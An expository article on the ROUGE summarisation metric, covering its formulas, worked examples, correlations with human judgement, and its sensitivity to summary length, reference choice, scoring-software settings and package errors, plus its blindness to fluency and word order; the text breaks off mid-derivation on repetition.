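# ROUGE in abstractive summarisation: its limits as a metric and its effects as a training reward

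## How ROUGE scores a summary

In automatic summarisation, a computer turns a long text, or a group of texts, into a short one that keeps the main points. An extractive summariser copies sentences or passages from the source. An abstractive summariser writes new text. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) describes an abstractive summary as a compressed paraphrase that may use words not in the source. People tend to summarise abstractively, but most programs were extractive until neural networks made abstractive summarisation practical in the mid-2010s.

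ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is the standard way to grade machine-written summaries without a human judge. It compares the machine's summary (the candidate) with one or more human-written summaries of the same source (the references) and counts the words and phrases they share. Chin-Yew Lin, then at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, published it in 2004. Researchers have used it to rank summarisers ever since, and some later trained models directly to raise their ROUGE scores.

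The need for such a score came from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), yearly comparisons that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 2001. Participating groups ran their programs on the same news articles, and NIST's assessors graded the resulting summaries. An assessor first split the reference into units, which were sentences or clauses. For each unit, the assessor marked every part of the candidate that shared content with it and estimated how much of the unit those parts expressed. In 2001 the choices were all, most, some, hardly any and none, which count as 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. The coverage score is the average over the units. If a reference has four units and the candidate expresses two of them fully, one by half and one not at all, its coverage is 2.5/4, or 0.625.

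Manual evaluation is slow. Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on DUC's scale would take more than 3,000 hours of human effort. Participation in the conference also rose from 15 research groups to over three dozen in six years, according to *DUC in context*. Developers who wanted to know whether a recent change to their program had helped could not wait for the next conference.

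Machine translation already had an automatic substitute for human judges called BLEU, which counts phrases shared with a human translation. In 2003 Lin and Hovy, in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, ran BLEU unmodified on the DUC 2001 summaries. On the single-document task, its ranking of the systems correlated with the assessors' ranking at 0.66 with one reference and 0.82 with three. BLEU measures precision, the share of the candidate that also occurs in the reference, whereas the assessors had judged recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. Lin and Hovy then switched to recall and counted only single words. With one reference, the rank correlation was 0.95, and 0.99 when they ignored stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"). ROUGE is a packaged and extended version of this method.

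### The formulas and a worked example

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words: one word is a unigram, two are a bigram. ROUGE-N measures the overlap of n-grams, so ROUGE-1 compares words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. For a candidate C and a single reference R, write c(g) for the number of times the n-gram g occurs in the candidate and r(g) for the number of times it occurs in the reference. Then

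$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_g \min(c(g),\, r(g))}{\sum_g r(g)} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_g \min(c(g),\, r(g))}{\sum_g c(g)}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Lin's original ROUGE-N measures recall. The minimum in the numerator clips the count, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating a word more often than the reference contains it. If the reference is "the court rejected the appeal on monday" and the candidate is "the" repeated seven times, the candidate has only two matches, because the reference contains "the" twice.

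ROUGE-L does without a fixed n. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference sentence of m words and a candidate sentence of n words,

$$R_{lcs} = \frac{LCS}{m} \qquad P_{lcs} = \frac{LCS}{n} \qquad F_{lcs} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\, R_{lcs} P_{lcs}}{R_{lcs} + \beta^2 P_{lcs}}$$

The parameter β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. DUC used a very large β, so effectively only recall counted. When β = 1, the formula is the ordinary F1.

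Take the court sentence as the reference and move the date to the front:

- Reference: "the court rejected the appeal on monday"
- Candidate: "on monday the court rejected the appeal"

Both texts contain the same seven words, counting "the" twice, so all seven unigrams match and ROUGE-1 is 7/7, or 1.

For ROUGE-2, the reference contains six bigrams: "the court", "court rejected", "rejected the", "the appeal", "appeal on" and "on monday". The candidate also has six, and five of them match. The sixth is "monday the" instead of "appeal on", so ROUGE-2 is 5/6, or 0.83.

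ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, which here is "the court rejected the appeal", five words long. The words "on monday" also appear in both, but they come after those five words in the reference and before them in the candidate, so a common subsequence can't include both phrases. ROUGE-L is therefore 5/7, or 0.71. Because the texts are the same length, precision, recall and F1 are equal for each of the three measures. The two sentences mean the same thing, but the candidate scores 1 on ROUGE-1, 0.83 on ROUGE-2 and 0.71 on ROUGE-L.

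Lin's example shows why measuring word order seemed useful. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the bigram "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first candidate 3/4 and the second 2/4.

Summaries usually have several sentences, so ROUGE-L finds the LCS between each reference sentence and every candidate sentence, then counts the reference words that appear in at least one LCS. Suppose the candidate is "the court met on monday" followed by "the judges rejected the appeal". The first sentence matches "the", "court", "on" and "monday" in the reference, and the second matches both occurrences of "the", plus "rejected" and "appeal". Together they match all seven reference words, so recall is 7/7, while precision is 7/10 because the candidate has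 ten words.

When there are several references, Lin's package leaves one out, scores the candidate against each of the others, and keeps the highest score. It repeats this until each reference has been left out once, then averages the results. Human summaries from the reference pool can then be scored in the same way, against the same number of references, since each can be compared only with the others in the pool.

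The package has two further families of scores. ROUGE-W is a weighted form of ROUGE-L that gives more credit to consecutive matches. ROUGE-S counts matching pairs of words in the same order, with either any gap between them or a gap up to a set limit, and ROUGE-SU adds single words to that count. Neither family became as common as ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) names as the most widely used scores for abstractive summaries of single documents.

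### Lin's tests against human scores

Lin tested 17 versions of ROUGE on the DUC data from 2001, 2002 and 2003, which included assessors' coverage scores. For each task, Lin averaged each system's ROUGE scores and coverage scores over all its summaries, then computed the Pearson correlation between the two sets of averages. (A value of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.) Each item had three reference summaries in 2001, two in 2002 and four in 2003, but the assessors had judged against only one. The table gives results with a single reference and with the words unchanged.

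| DUC task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, one document, 100 words | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 2002, one document, 100 words | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2003, one document, 10 words | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 2001, several documents, 100 words | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 2002, several documents, 100 words | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
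| 2003, several documents, 100 words | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

ROUGE owes its reputation to the results in the upper half of the table. For single documents, it ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the assessors did, and in 2002 the agreement was almost perfect. The ten-word headlines are a partial exception, since ROUGE-2 did clearly worse on them, presumably because such short texts have few bigrams to match.

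The correlations in the lower half are much weaker. With 14 systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.532 to be significant at the 95% level, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L both fell short of that on the 2001 multi-document task. Much of the trouble with ROUGE-1 came from common words. When Lin reduced words to their stems and removed stopwords, its correlation on that task rose from 0.48 to 0.86. Adding references helped less consistently. On the 2003 task, going from one reference to four raised ROUGE-2's correlation from 0.69 to 0.79 but left ROUGE-1's at 0.58. Lin suspected that about 30 summaries per system were too few for stable human scores, and left achieving high correlation on multi-document summaries as an open problem.

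In a companion paper, *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, Lin measured how sample size affects ROUGE's correlation with human coverage scores. Lin drew a given number of summaries at random from each DUC 2001 system, computed the correlation, and repeated this 1,000 times. On the single-document task, ROUGE-1's average correlation was 0.02 with one summary per system, 0.60 with 31, and 0.83 with 136. Allowing for estimation error, Lin needed 86 documents to establish a significant correlation with one reference, or 71 with three. The human scores were noisy too. When assessors graded the same pair of texts more than once, they agreed with themselves about 82% of the time on single-document summaries and 92% on multi-document ones.

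The 2004 evidence supports ROUGE for comparing systems over a large set of documents. It gives little support for relying on the score of a single summary, and Lin wrote that diagnosing errors at that level would require multiple references. But training uses ROUGE to score one output at a time, usually against one reference.

The tests also measured only content selection, meaning whether a summary includes the points in the reference. DUC's assessors had graded grammaticality, cohesion and coherence on separate scales, and Lin's correlations leave those grades out. In his slides for the Barcelona workshop where ROUGE appeared, Lin wrote that n-grams longer than one word estimate fluency, but the results on the slides are again correlations with coverage. The same slides list the matching of synonyms and paraphrases as ongoing work, so a candidate gets no credit for "dismissed" where the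 reference has "rejected". The calculation does not use the source document, so ROUGE cannot check a candidate's statements against it.

In 2004, NIST graded four of the five DUC tasks by ROUGE alone, according to its *DUC 2004* page. In 2005, according to NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*, it used official ROUGE scores alongside human judgements of linguistic quality and of how well each summary answered the request it was written for.

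### From a length limit to F1

Recall has an obvious weakness: a longer summary can only gain by it. Take three candidates for the court sentence and compute ROUGE-1.

| Candidate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on monday the court rejected the appeal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the court rejected the appeal | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| on monday the court rejected the appeal and ordered the company to pay costs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

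By recall the third candidate is as good as the first, although half of its words match nothing in the reference.

DUC avoided the problem with a length limit. In 2004 NIST cut every very short summary at 75 bytes and every longer one at 665 bytes before scoring, and gave no bonus for using less. NIST said it was modelling an application with a fixed amount of space, where text beyond the limit is useless and unused space is wasted. If all candidates have the same space, recall compares them fairly and precision adds little. In 2005 the limit was 250 words, and the official scores were the recall versions of ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4, which allows gaps of up to four words.

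Neural summarisers broke with this arrangement because their output has no preset length. Nallapati and colleagues argued for scoring them with full-length F1. They reasoned that length limits differ between datasets, which makes results hard to compare, and that recall without a limit unfairly favours long summaries. F1 needs no limit and can still penalise excess length through precision. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found that the rest of the neural literature adopted F1 "without further discussion".

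The change to F1 was not quite complete. For example, *Pretraining-Based Natural Language Generation for Text Summarization* (2019) reports full-length F1 on one news dataset but, to match earlier work, limited-length recall on another. F1 also suits some kinds of system better than others. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) describes an extractive model that always outputs three whole sentences, and notes that this gives high recall at the expense of precision.

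### The CNN/Daily Mail dataset

Most of the experiments in the following sections use one collection of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which publish short bullet-point highlights with their stories. Earlier researchers had turned these highlights into fill-in-the-blank questions to test reading comprehension. Nallapati and colleagues restored the bullets to their original order and treated them as a summary, with each bullet as one sentence. This gave 286,817 article-summary pairs for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,487 for testing. In the training set, the average article has 766 words in about 30 sentences, and the average summary has 53 words in just under four.

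Researchers adopted the CNN/Daily Mail dataset for its size. The DUC collections for 2003 and 2004 have 624 and 500 pairs, far too few to train a large neural network, and their summaries in this line of work are single sentences. However, each CNN/Daily Mail article has only one reference, written as highlights for a website and not as a model summary for an evaluation. The scoring also differs from Lin's tests, using F1 with no length limit instead of recall, and the summaries being scored increasingly contain newly written sentences. The correlations with human judgement reported in 2004 do not necessarily hold under these conditions, so later researchers had to measure them again.

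Papers usually multiply ROUGE by 100, so an F1 of 0.35 becomes 35 points. The first neural results on CNN/Daily Mail were 32.49 for ROUGE-1, 11.84 for ROUGE-2 and 29.47 for ROUGE-L. Nallapati and colleagues noticed that the model's summaries sometimes repeated phrases or entire sentences. When they discouraged the model from returning to parts of the article it had already used, it repeated itself less and scored 35.46, 13.30 and 32.65.

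Differences of a point or two decide many comparisons on this dataset, and summary length alone can produce them. Sun and colleagues scored four summarisers on the test set while varying the length of their output. F1 rose steeply with length and then declined slowly, and none of the four scored better beyond about 100 words than it had with shorter summaries. The 16 systems they compared from the literature averaged between 43 and 85 words, which is mostly on the rising part of the curve. A program that picked sentences from the article at random scored 24.5 points on ROUGE-1 at 43 words and 29.6 at 85, so length alone added about five points. Nallapati and colleagues chose F1 so that longer summaries would not have an unfair advantage, but over most of this range they still have one.

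Sun and colleagues proposed dividing a system's F1 by that of the random program at the same length, which changed some rankings. TextRank, an extractive method that picks the sentences most similar to the rest of the article, scores 36.3 points with summaries of up to 70 words and 34.5 with summaries of up to 50. After the correction, the shorter version scores higher, at 1.33 times the random score against 1.26 for the longer one. The usual baseline of copying an article's first three sentences also does worse after the correction. Its summaries average 85 words, the longest of the 16, and its uncorrected score of 40.1 points had beaten many neural systems.

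Longer summaries do tell the reader more, though, so not all of this is an artefact. In a small pilot with a different set of news articles, Sun and colleagues asked people to rate how informative summaries were on a scale from 1 to 7. Summaries made of an article's opening sentences averaged 4.13 when limited to 50 words and 5.22 when limited to 110. Unless summaries are the same length, neither ROUGE nor the raters' scores can distinguish the benefit of extra length from skill in choosing what to include.

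## How the score depends on the chosen reference and the software

The candidate "judges dismissed his challenge this week" scores zero on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L against the reference "the court rejected the appeal on monday", because the two sentences have no word in common, even though they could describe the same ruling. The unrelated sentence "the team won the match on monday" scores 4/7, or 0.57, on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, because it shares "the" (twice), "on" and "monday" with the reference.

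Whole summaries rarely score this low, since two people who summarise the same article will usually repeat its names, numbers and key terms. But the penalty applies wherever a summariser rewords, and abstractive summarisers reword more than extractive ones. A single reference records one writer's choice of words, and ROUGE counts every other choice as a miss. It also treats all misses alike. *Abstractive Summarization Using Attentive Neural Techniques* (2018) gives an example in which a wrong replacement for a word scores the same as a reasonable one. In the court sentence, changing "rejected" to "dismissed", which keeps the meaning, gives the same ROUGE-1 score of 6/7 as changing it to "upheld", which reverses the meaning.

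### Scores and rankings under different references

Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, measured how much the choice of reference matters in practice. They used three datasets with several human summaries per document:

- SummEval has 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, each with its original highlights and ten further summaries by crowd workers.
- GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres, each with five summaries written to detailed guidelines.
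- The headline task of DUC 2004 has 489 news articles, most with four references of at most 75 characters.

They first scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same document. Averaged over the references, ROUGE-L was 28.5 points on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC 2004. *Abstractive Summarization Using Attentive Neural Techniques* cites earlier work in which the best human summariser on DUC 2004 reached only 31.7 points on ROUGE-1. So 100 points is not a realistic ceiling, and a score of 40 does not mean a summary is 40% as good as a human's.

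Human summaries of the same article also score very differently from one another. On SummEval, the ROUGE-1 gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring human summary of an article averaged about 35 points, compared with less than 20 among the outputs of different summarisers. (The figures are only roughly comparable, because each human summary was scored against one reference fewer.) The original CNN/Daily Mail highlights scored below nearly all the machine outputs on measures of n-gram overlap with the ten crowd-written summaries. Those highlights, some of which contain statements that the article does not support, are the only reference in the standard CNN/Daily Mail evaluation.

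Researchers mostly use ROUGE to rank systems, so low scores would do little harm if every summariser lost the same amount. To test the rankings, Casola and colleagues drew one reference at random for each document, scored every system against that set, and ranked the systems. They did this 100 times and compared the rankings pair by pair using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The table gives the average correlations for ROUGE and, for comparison, two newer metrics. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in context, and BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings.

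| Dataset | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 20 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GUMSum | 4 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| DUC 2004 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

A correlation of 0.51 means that two rankings put roughly a quarter of the system pairs in opposite order. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so a different but equally valid set of references would reverse the order of about 47 of them. Some pairs of rankings on SummEval had a slightly negative correlation.

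DUC 2004 is the clear exception. Casola and colleagues suspect that its rankings are stable because the summaries are very short, but their scores suggest two other reasons. The four systems, all large language models, are much further apart on DUC 2004 (ROUGE-1 from 37.4 to 47.7) than on SummEval (35.9 to 37.5). DUC 2004 also has almost five times as many documents, so random variation averages out more. By the same reasoning, rankings on the full CNN/Daily Mail test set of 11,487 articles should be steadier than those on SummEval's 100. However, a larger test set doesn't remove a consistent bias, which could arise here because all the CNN/Daily Mail references are highlights in the house style of two news websites.

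Casola and colleagues also compared ROUGE with new ratings from three master's students, who scored the GUMSum summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The students did not know which summaries came from people and which from language models. For individual model-written summaries, the correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was weak or absent, and using more references did not improve it. On SummEval, whose ratings cover 16 older systems, the correlations were also weak but somewhat higher, and they rose as references were added. The GUMSum correlations were low partly because every model's summaries were rated highly, with averages between 4.1 and 4.8 on each scale, which left little variation for any metric to predict.

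The raters often preferred the models' summaries to the human ones. Claude 3.5's summaries averaged 4.75 for coherence, compared with 4.54 for the human summaries. The raters chose a given Claude summary as the best of its set 17% of the time, and a given human summary 9% of the time. A metric that treats the reference as ideal, such as ROUGE, lowers a summary's score for differing from the reference even when the differences make the summary better.

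ROUGE is still the default metric. Casola and colleagues surveyed summarisation papers from the 2023 and 2024 editions of three language-processing conferences and found that 79% used ROUGE. BERTScore was the next most common, at 44%.

### Combining several references

With more than one reference, the evaluator has to combine several scores into one, usually by taking the highest (maximum pooling) or the mean (average pooling). The two methods can favour different summaries. Suppose the court story has a second reference, "judges dismissed the challenge this week". The table gives ROUGE-1 F1 for two candidates.

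| Candidate | First reference | Second reference | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judges dismissed his challenge this week | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| the court dismissed the challenge | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Maximum pooling scores the first candidate higher, since it nearly copies one reference, though it shares nothing with the other, while average pooling scores the second higher, since it mixes words from both. Taking the maximum fits the idea that a summary only needs to resemble one good answer. Lin's original package does this within the leave-one-out procedure. Averaging gives more credit to wording that several writers chose.

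Casola and colleagues found that average pooling gave more stable rankings than maximum pooling. With maximum pooling on SummEval, ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore with one. With average pooling and more than three references, ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore.

Stable rankings can still be wrong, and some evidence favours taking the maximum score across references. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each reference in ten ways, for example by changing the sentence structure, formality or synonyms. On SummEval, the extra references improved the agreement of several metrics, including ROUGE, with human ratings on almost every scale. They compared maximum and average pooling only on machine translation, using six metrics that did not include ROUGE. For Chinese-to-English translation, maximum pooling raised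 the average correlation with human scores by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, while average pooling lowered it by 1.1. They attribute the difference to poor references, which add noise to an average but do not affect a maximum.

Rewriting references is much cheaper than commissioning new summaries, and some researchers have gone further and trained summarisers on references written by strong models. But rewriting a reference changes only its wording, so it can't represent how people who summarise an article independently disagree about which facts to include. Casola and colleagues add that language models' summaries vary less than people's, so relying on them could introduce a bias.

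Papers do not always say how they combined multiple references. Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, tried to reproduce published correlations between ROUGE and SummEval's human ratings. The original paper did not say whether it used all the references or how it combined them. Herserant and Guigue found a correlation of 0.06 between ROUGE-2 and fluency, compared with the published 0.159. Their correlation between ROUGE-1 and relevance was closer to the published one, at 0.30 compared with 0.326.

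### Matching meanings instead of spellings

Another way to reduce the paraphrase penalty is to keep the references but loosen the matching, most simply with a dictionary of synonyms. Ganesan (2018), in *ROUGE 2.0*, illustrates this with a phone review. The reference is "The phone is very lightweight. The display is also very bright and clear." and the candidate is "Lightweight phone. Bright screen. Screen is very clear." With stopwords removed, ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.727. It rises to 0.909 when the program treats "screen" and "display" as the same word. Ganesan did not test whether such scores agree better with human judgement. A dictionary would help only partly with the court example. It might link "dismissed" to "rejected", but it would not link "this week" to "on monday", because one is a vaguer date than the other.

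*Better Summarization Evaluation with Word Embeddings for ROUGE* (Ng and Abrecht, 2015) replaced the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. The paper's variant, ROUGE-WE, scores the similarity of two words by multiplying their lists together (a dot product). A summary that says "raining heavily" can then score against a reference that says "pouring". For bigrams, ROUGE-WE first combines the embeddings of the two words by multiplication.

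An embedding gives each spelling a single list of numbers, even when the word has several senses. ShafieiBavani, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantically Motivated Approach to Compute ROUGE Scores*, tried to separate the senses with WordNet, a database that links word senses by relations such as synonymy. Their program, GROUGE, picks the sense of each word that best fits the other text, so "fire" is taken to mean dismissal from a job when it is compared with "terminate". It then takes many random steps through WordNet from each text's chosen senses and compares which parts of the network it visits most. The final score gives equal weight to this similarity and to the ordinary count of exact matches. Leaving out the exact matches reduced agreement with human scores.

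Both groups tested their variants on data from the 2011 Text Analysis Conference, the successor to DUC, where 51 systems each summarised 44 sets of news articles. The table gives rank correlations between the metrics and two human scores, pyramid and responsiveness. For the pyramid score, people identify units of content in the references and look for them in the candidate. Responsiveness is a single rating of how well the summary supplies the requested information and how well it reads.

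| Metric | Pyramid | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| ROUGE-WE-1 | 0.914 | 0.819 |
| GROUGE-1 | 0.916 | 0.822 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.894 | 0.790 |
| ROUGE-WE-2 | 0.898 | 0.797 |
| GROUGE-2 | 0.921 | 0.863 |

Embeddings made almost no difference here, and ROUGE-WE-1 had a slightly lower Pearson correlation than plain ROUGE-1. GROUGE-2 shows a real gain. However, neither test is much evidence of how well the metrics handle paraphrase. As Ng and Abrecht acknowledge, the systems at the conference were mostly extractive, so their summaries contained little rewording, and plain ROUGE already ranked them well. GROUGE also depends on WordNet, which often lacks rare names, acronyms and jargon. For these, the program matches the words themselves instead.

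ROUGE also gives every word the same weight, a weakness that *ROUGE-K* (Takeshita, Ponzetto and Eckert, 2024) addresses. In one of the paper's examples, the reference describes a method that matters for conserving the Hawaiian language. A candidate that never mentions Hawaiian scores 27.45 on ROUGE-1, while one that does scores 26.09. The paper's metric, also called ROUGE-K, is the share of the reference's keywords that the candidate contains. The program selects as keywords the words and phrases that appear in several references or, if there is only one, in both that reference and the document's title.

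Takeshita and colleagues asked four graduate students to choose the more relevant of two summaries. ROUGE-1 matched their choice in 61% of cases for scientific papers and 64% for news, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. ROUGE-K matched it substantially more often, but the comparison somewhat favoured ROUGE-K because it included only pairs with different ROUGE-K scores.

Scoring by keywords also reduces the advantage of models that have learned the style of the references. On summaries of scientific papers, BART, which was fine-tuned on the dataset, scored 43.9 on ROUGE-1, while Llama 2, which was not, scored 36.3. On ROUGE-K, Llama 2 was slightly ahead, by 44.4 to 41.4. Takeshita and colleagues describe the two models' ROUGE-K results as comparable, but on news BART scored 56.1 and Llama 2 only 35.9. ROUGE-K still needs exact matches, so a synonym of a keyword scores nothing. It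 also ignores context, so a false statement containing the right keywords gets full credit, as would a bare list of them.

### Settings that change the score

ROUGE has options that change the score even when the candidate and reference stay the same. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, measured their effect on a baseline summariser that copies an article's first three sentences. The starting point was the F1 score from Lin's original program, ROUGE-1.5.5, on the roughly 13,000 articles of the CNN/Daily Mail validation set. The table shows how many points each change added or removed.

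| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce words to their stems | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove stopwords | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Split sentences at every full stop | none | none | −3.44 |
| Do not split sentences | none | none | −11.17 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *Average gap between the five leading models* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

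Stemming, which lets "rejects" match "rejected", raises ROUGE-1 by about three times the average gap between the leading models. Grusky suspects that about half of published scores use stemming.

Tokenisation, or dividing a text into words, barely matters for English news, where switching to another common tokeniser changed the scores by less than 0.01 points. It can matter much more in other languages. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that a widely used ROUGE package from Hugging Face can return scores at or near zero for non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokeniser. *XL-HeadTags* (2024) notes that some languages have no stemmer or word tokeniser, which makes their ROUGE scores unfairly low. It offers a scorer for 104 languages that splits words into smaller fragments instead.

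Sentence splitting affects ROUGE-L so much because the measure has two versions, as *OrderSum* (2025) explains. One compares the texts sentence by sentence and pools the matches, as Lin's program does. The other treats each summary as one string of words and finds a single longest common subsequence. Suppose the reference is "the court rejected the appeal" followed by "the company will pay costs", and the candidate has the same two sentences in the opposite order. Sentence by sentence, all ten words match and ROUGE-L is 1. Across the whole summary, the longest common subsequence has only five words, so ROUGE-L is 0.5.

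The sentence-level version of ROUGE-L ignores sentence order, while the whole-summary version can penalise a harmless rearrangement. Papers call both versions ROUGE-L. They also give a model trained to raise ROUGE-L different incentives, since the reward depends on sentence order only in the whole-summary version.

### Errors in scoring software

Readers could allow for these differences if papers reported their settings, but few do. Grusky searched about 100,000 machine-learning papers, found 2,834 that computed ROUGE, and reviewed how each had done it. Of these, 5% listed the parameters and 35% named the software package. 20% gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation, by a lenient standard that also accepted working evaluation code.

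Grusky then ran 17 unofficial packages on the three-sentence baseline and compared each summary's score with its ROUGE-1.5.5 score. Only one package reproduced the original scores throughout. The table shows how often six of the others gave wrong scores with stemming switched off.

| Package | ROUGE-1 wrong | ROUGE-L wrong | Known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's captioning package (MS/rouge) | not offered | 100% | weights recall above precision |
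| Google's rouge-score | 0% | 97% | uses whole-summary ROUGE-L by default |
| pyrouge (the version Grusky labels BZ) | 46% | 56% | stems even when told not to |
| files2rouge | 0% | 83% | splits sentences at every full stop |
| ROUGE 2.0 | 98% | 100% | removes stopwords by default, among other differences |
| pyrouge (the version labelled AJ) | 100% | 100% | counts each character as a word |

These percentages count every score that differs from the original, however slightly, so they do not show how large the errors are. Some are modest. The Microsoft package sets β, the weight of recall in the F-score, to 1.2 instead of 1, apparently because a programmer confused two of the original program's options. This adds 1.2 points to the baseline's ROUGE-L. Re-splitting at full stops, as files2rouge does, lowers the score by about 3.4 points, and leaving the sentences unsplit lowers it by about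 11. Google's package can also compute the sentence-level version, and with that option and no stemming it matched the original on every summary.

The largest error comes from the pyrouge version that counts characters as words. Almost any two English texts share most of their letters and many short runs of letters, which inflates the scores. On the test set, the baseline's ROUGE-1 rose from 40.34 to 73.89 and its ROUGE-2 from 17.55 to 55.80. BRIO, the best real model in Grusky's comparison, scored 47.78 and 23.55. The package runs Lin's program internally, so a paper that used it could truthfully report "official" ROUGE scores.

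Of the papers that named a package, 76% (755 papers) named one with scoring errors. Grusky estimates that over 2,000 papers used faulty software, assuming that authors who named no package chose the same way as those who did. The number with materially wrong results on summarisation is probably lower. The 755 include 125 that cite the pyrouge version with forced stemming, which agreed with the original on every summary when stemming was meant to be on, and 221 that cite the Microsoft package, which is most popular for image captions and other tasks. Authors who score all their systems with the same package and settings can still compare them with one another, even if the absolute scores are wrong.

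The risk is greater when researchers copy earlier scores into their own tables, which is how most leaderboards grow. The summarisation models BART and PEGASUS have published ROUGE-1 scores of 44.16 and 44.17 on CNN/Daily Mail, an apparent tie. According to Grusky, PEGASUS's score was computed with stemming and BART's apparently without it. If stemming would raise BART's score about as much as it raised the three-sentence baseline's, BART is ahead by more than 1.5 points.

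## What ROUGE misses in fluency and word order

ROUGE has no separate term for grammar or coherence, so bad writing lowers a candidate's score only when it breaks up words or phrases that would otherwise match the reference. The table gives F1 scores for five candidates, again with "the court rejected the appeal on monday" as the reference.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
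| on monday the court rejected the appeal | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| rejected the appeal on monday the court | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| monday on appeal the rejected court the | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| the court rejected the appeal on | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| the court rejected the appeal | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The third candidate is the reference written backwards. ROUGE-1 ignores order, so the score stays at 1. ROUGE-2 falls to 0 because no pair of neighbouring words survives. ROUGE-L falls to 3/7 because the longest sequence that both texts contain in order, "the court the", has three words. So ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L respond to thorough scrambling.

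They respond much less reliably to milder damage. The second candidate is broken English, yet it gets the same three scores as the first, which is a good sentence. Both swap two pieces of the reference, and the formulas don't measure whether the cut falls in a sensible place. The fourth candidate stops in the middle of a phrase and still scores 0.92 on ROUGE-L, while the first scores 0.71. It also scores higher than the fifth candidate, which is complete, because the stray "on" is one more matching word.

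ROUGE-2 can miss scrambled word order because it compares only pairs of adjacent words. If someone cuts a reference into k pieces and shuffles them, at most k − 1 of its bigrams disappear, one for each cut. The average CNN/Daily Mail reference has 53 words, and so about 52 bigrams. If a reference of that length were cut into ten pieces and shuffled, it would still score at least 43/52, or 0.83, on ROUGE-2, far more than any real summariser achieves.

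ROUGE is even less sensitive to the order of whole sentences. *OrderSum* shows why that order matters with a story about a cancer treatment. One sentence says that the treatment is still in animal testing, and the next begins "Despite this, the announcement sparked massive investment". If the two sentences are swapped, "this" no longer refers to the lack of human trials. The paper also compares all six orderings of three sentences about a plane struck by lightning, scoring each against the others. ROUGE-1 and sentence-level ROUGE-L were 1.0 for every pair. ROUGE-2 never fell below 0.972, because rearranging three sentences breaks at most two of about 70 bigrams. Only whole-summary ROUGE-L fell clearly when the order changed, but earlier papers on extractive summarisation mostly used the sentence-level version.

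### Repetition

A candidate that contains the court sentence twice has 14 words, but because of clipping only seven of them can match. Recall is 7/7, the same as for a single copy, though the repetition takes up space if there is a length limit. Precision drops to 7/14, which lowers F1 to 0.67.

F1 doesn't always fall when a summary repeats itself, though. For a candidate of c words and a reference of r words with M matches, F1 simplifies to 2M/(c + r). Adding k words, of which m match, raises the score whenever

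$$\frac{m}{k} > \frac{M}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

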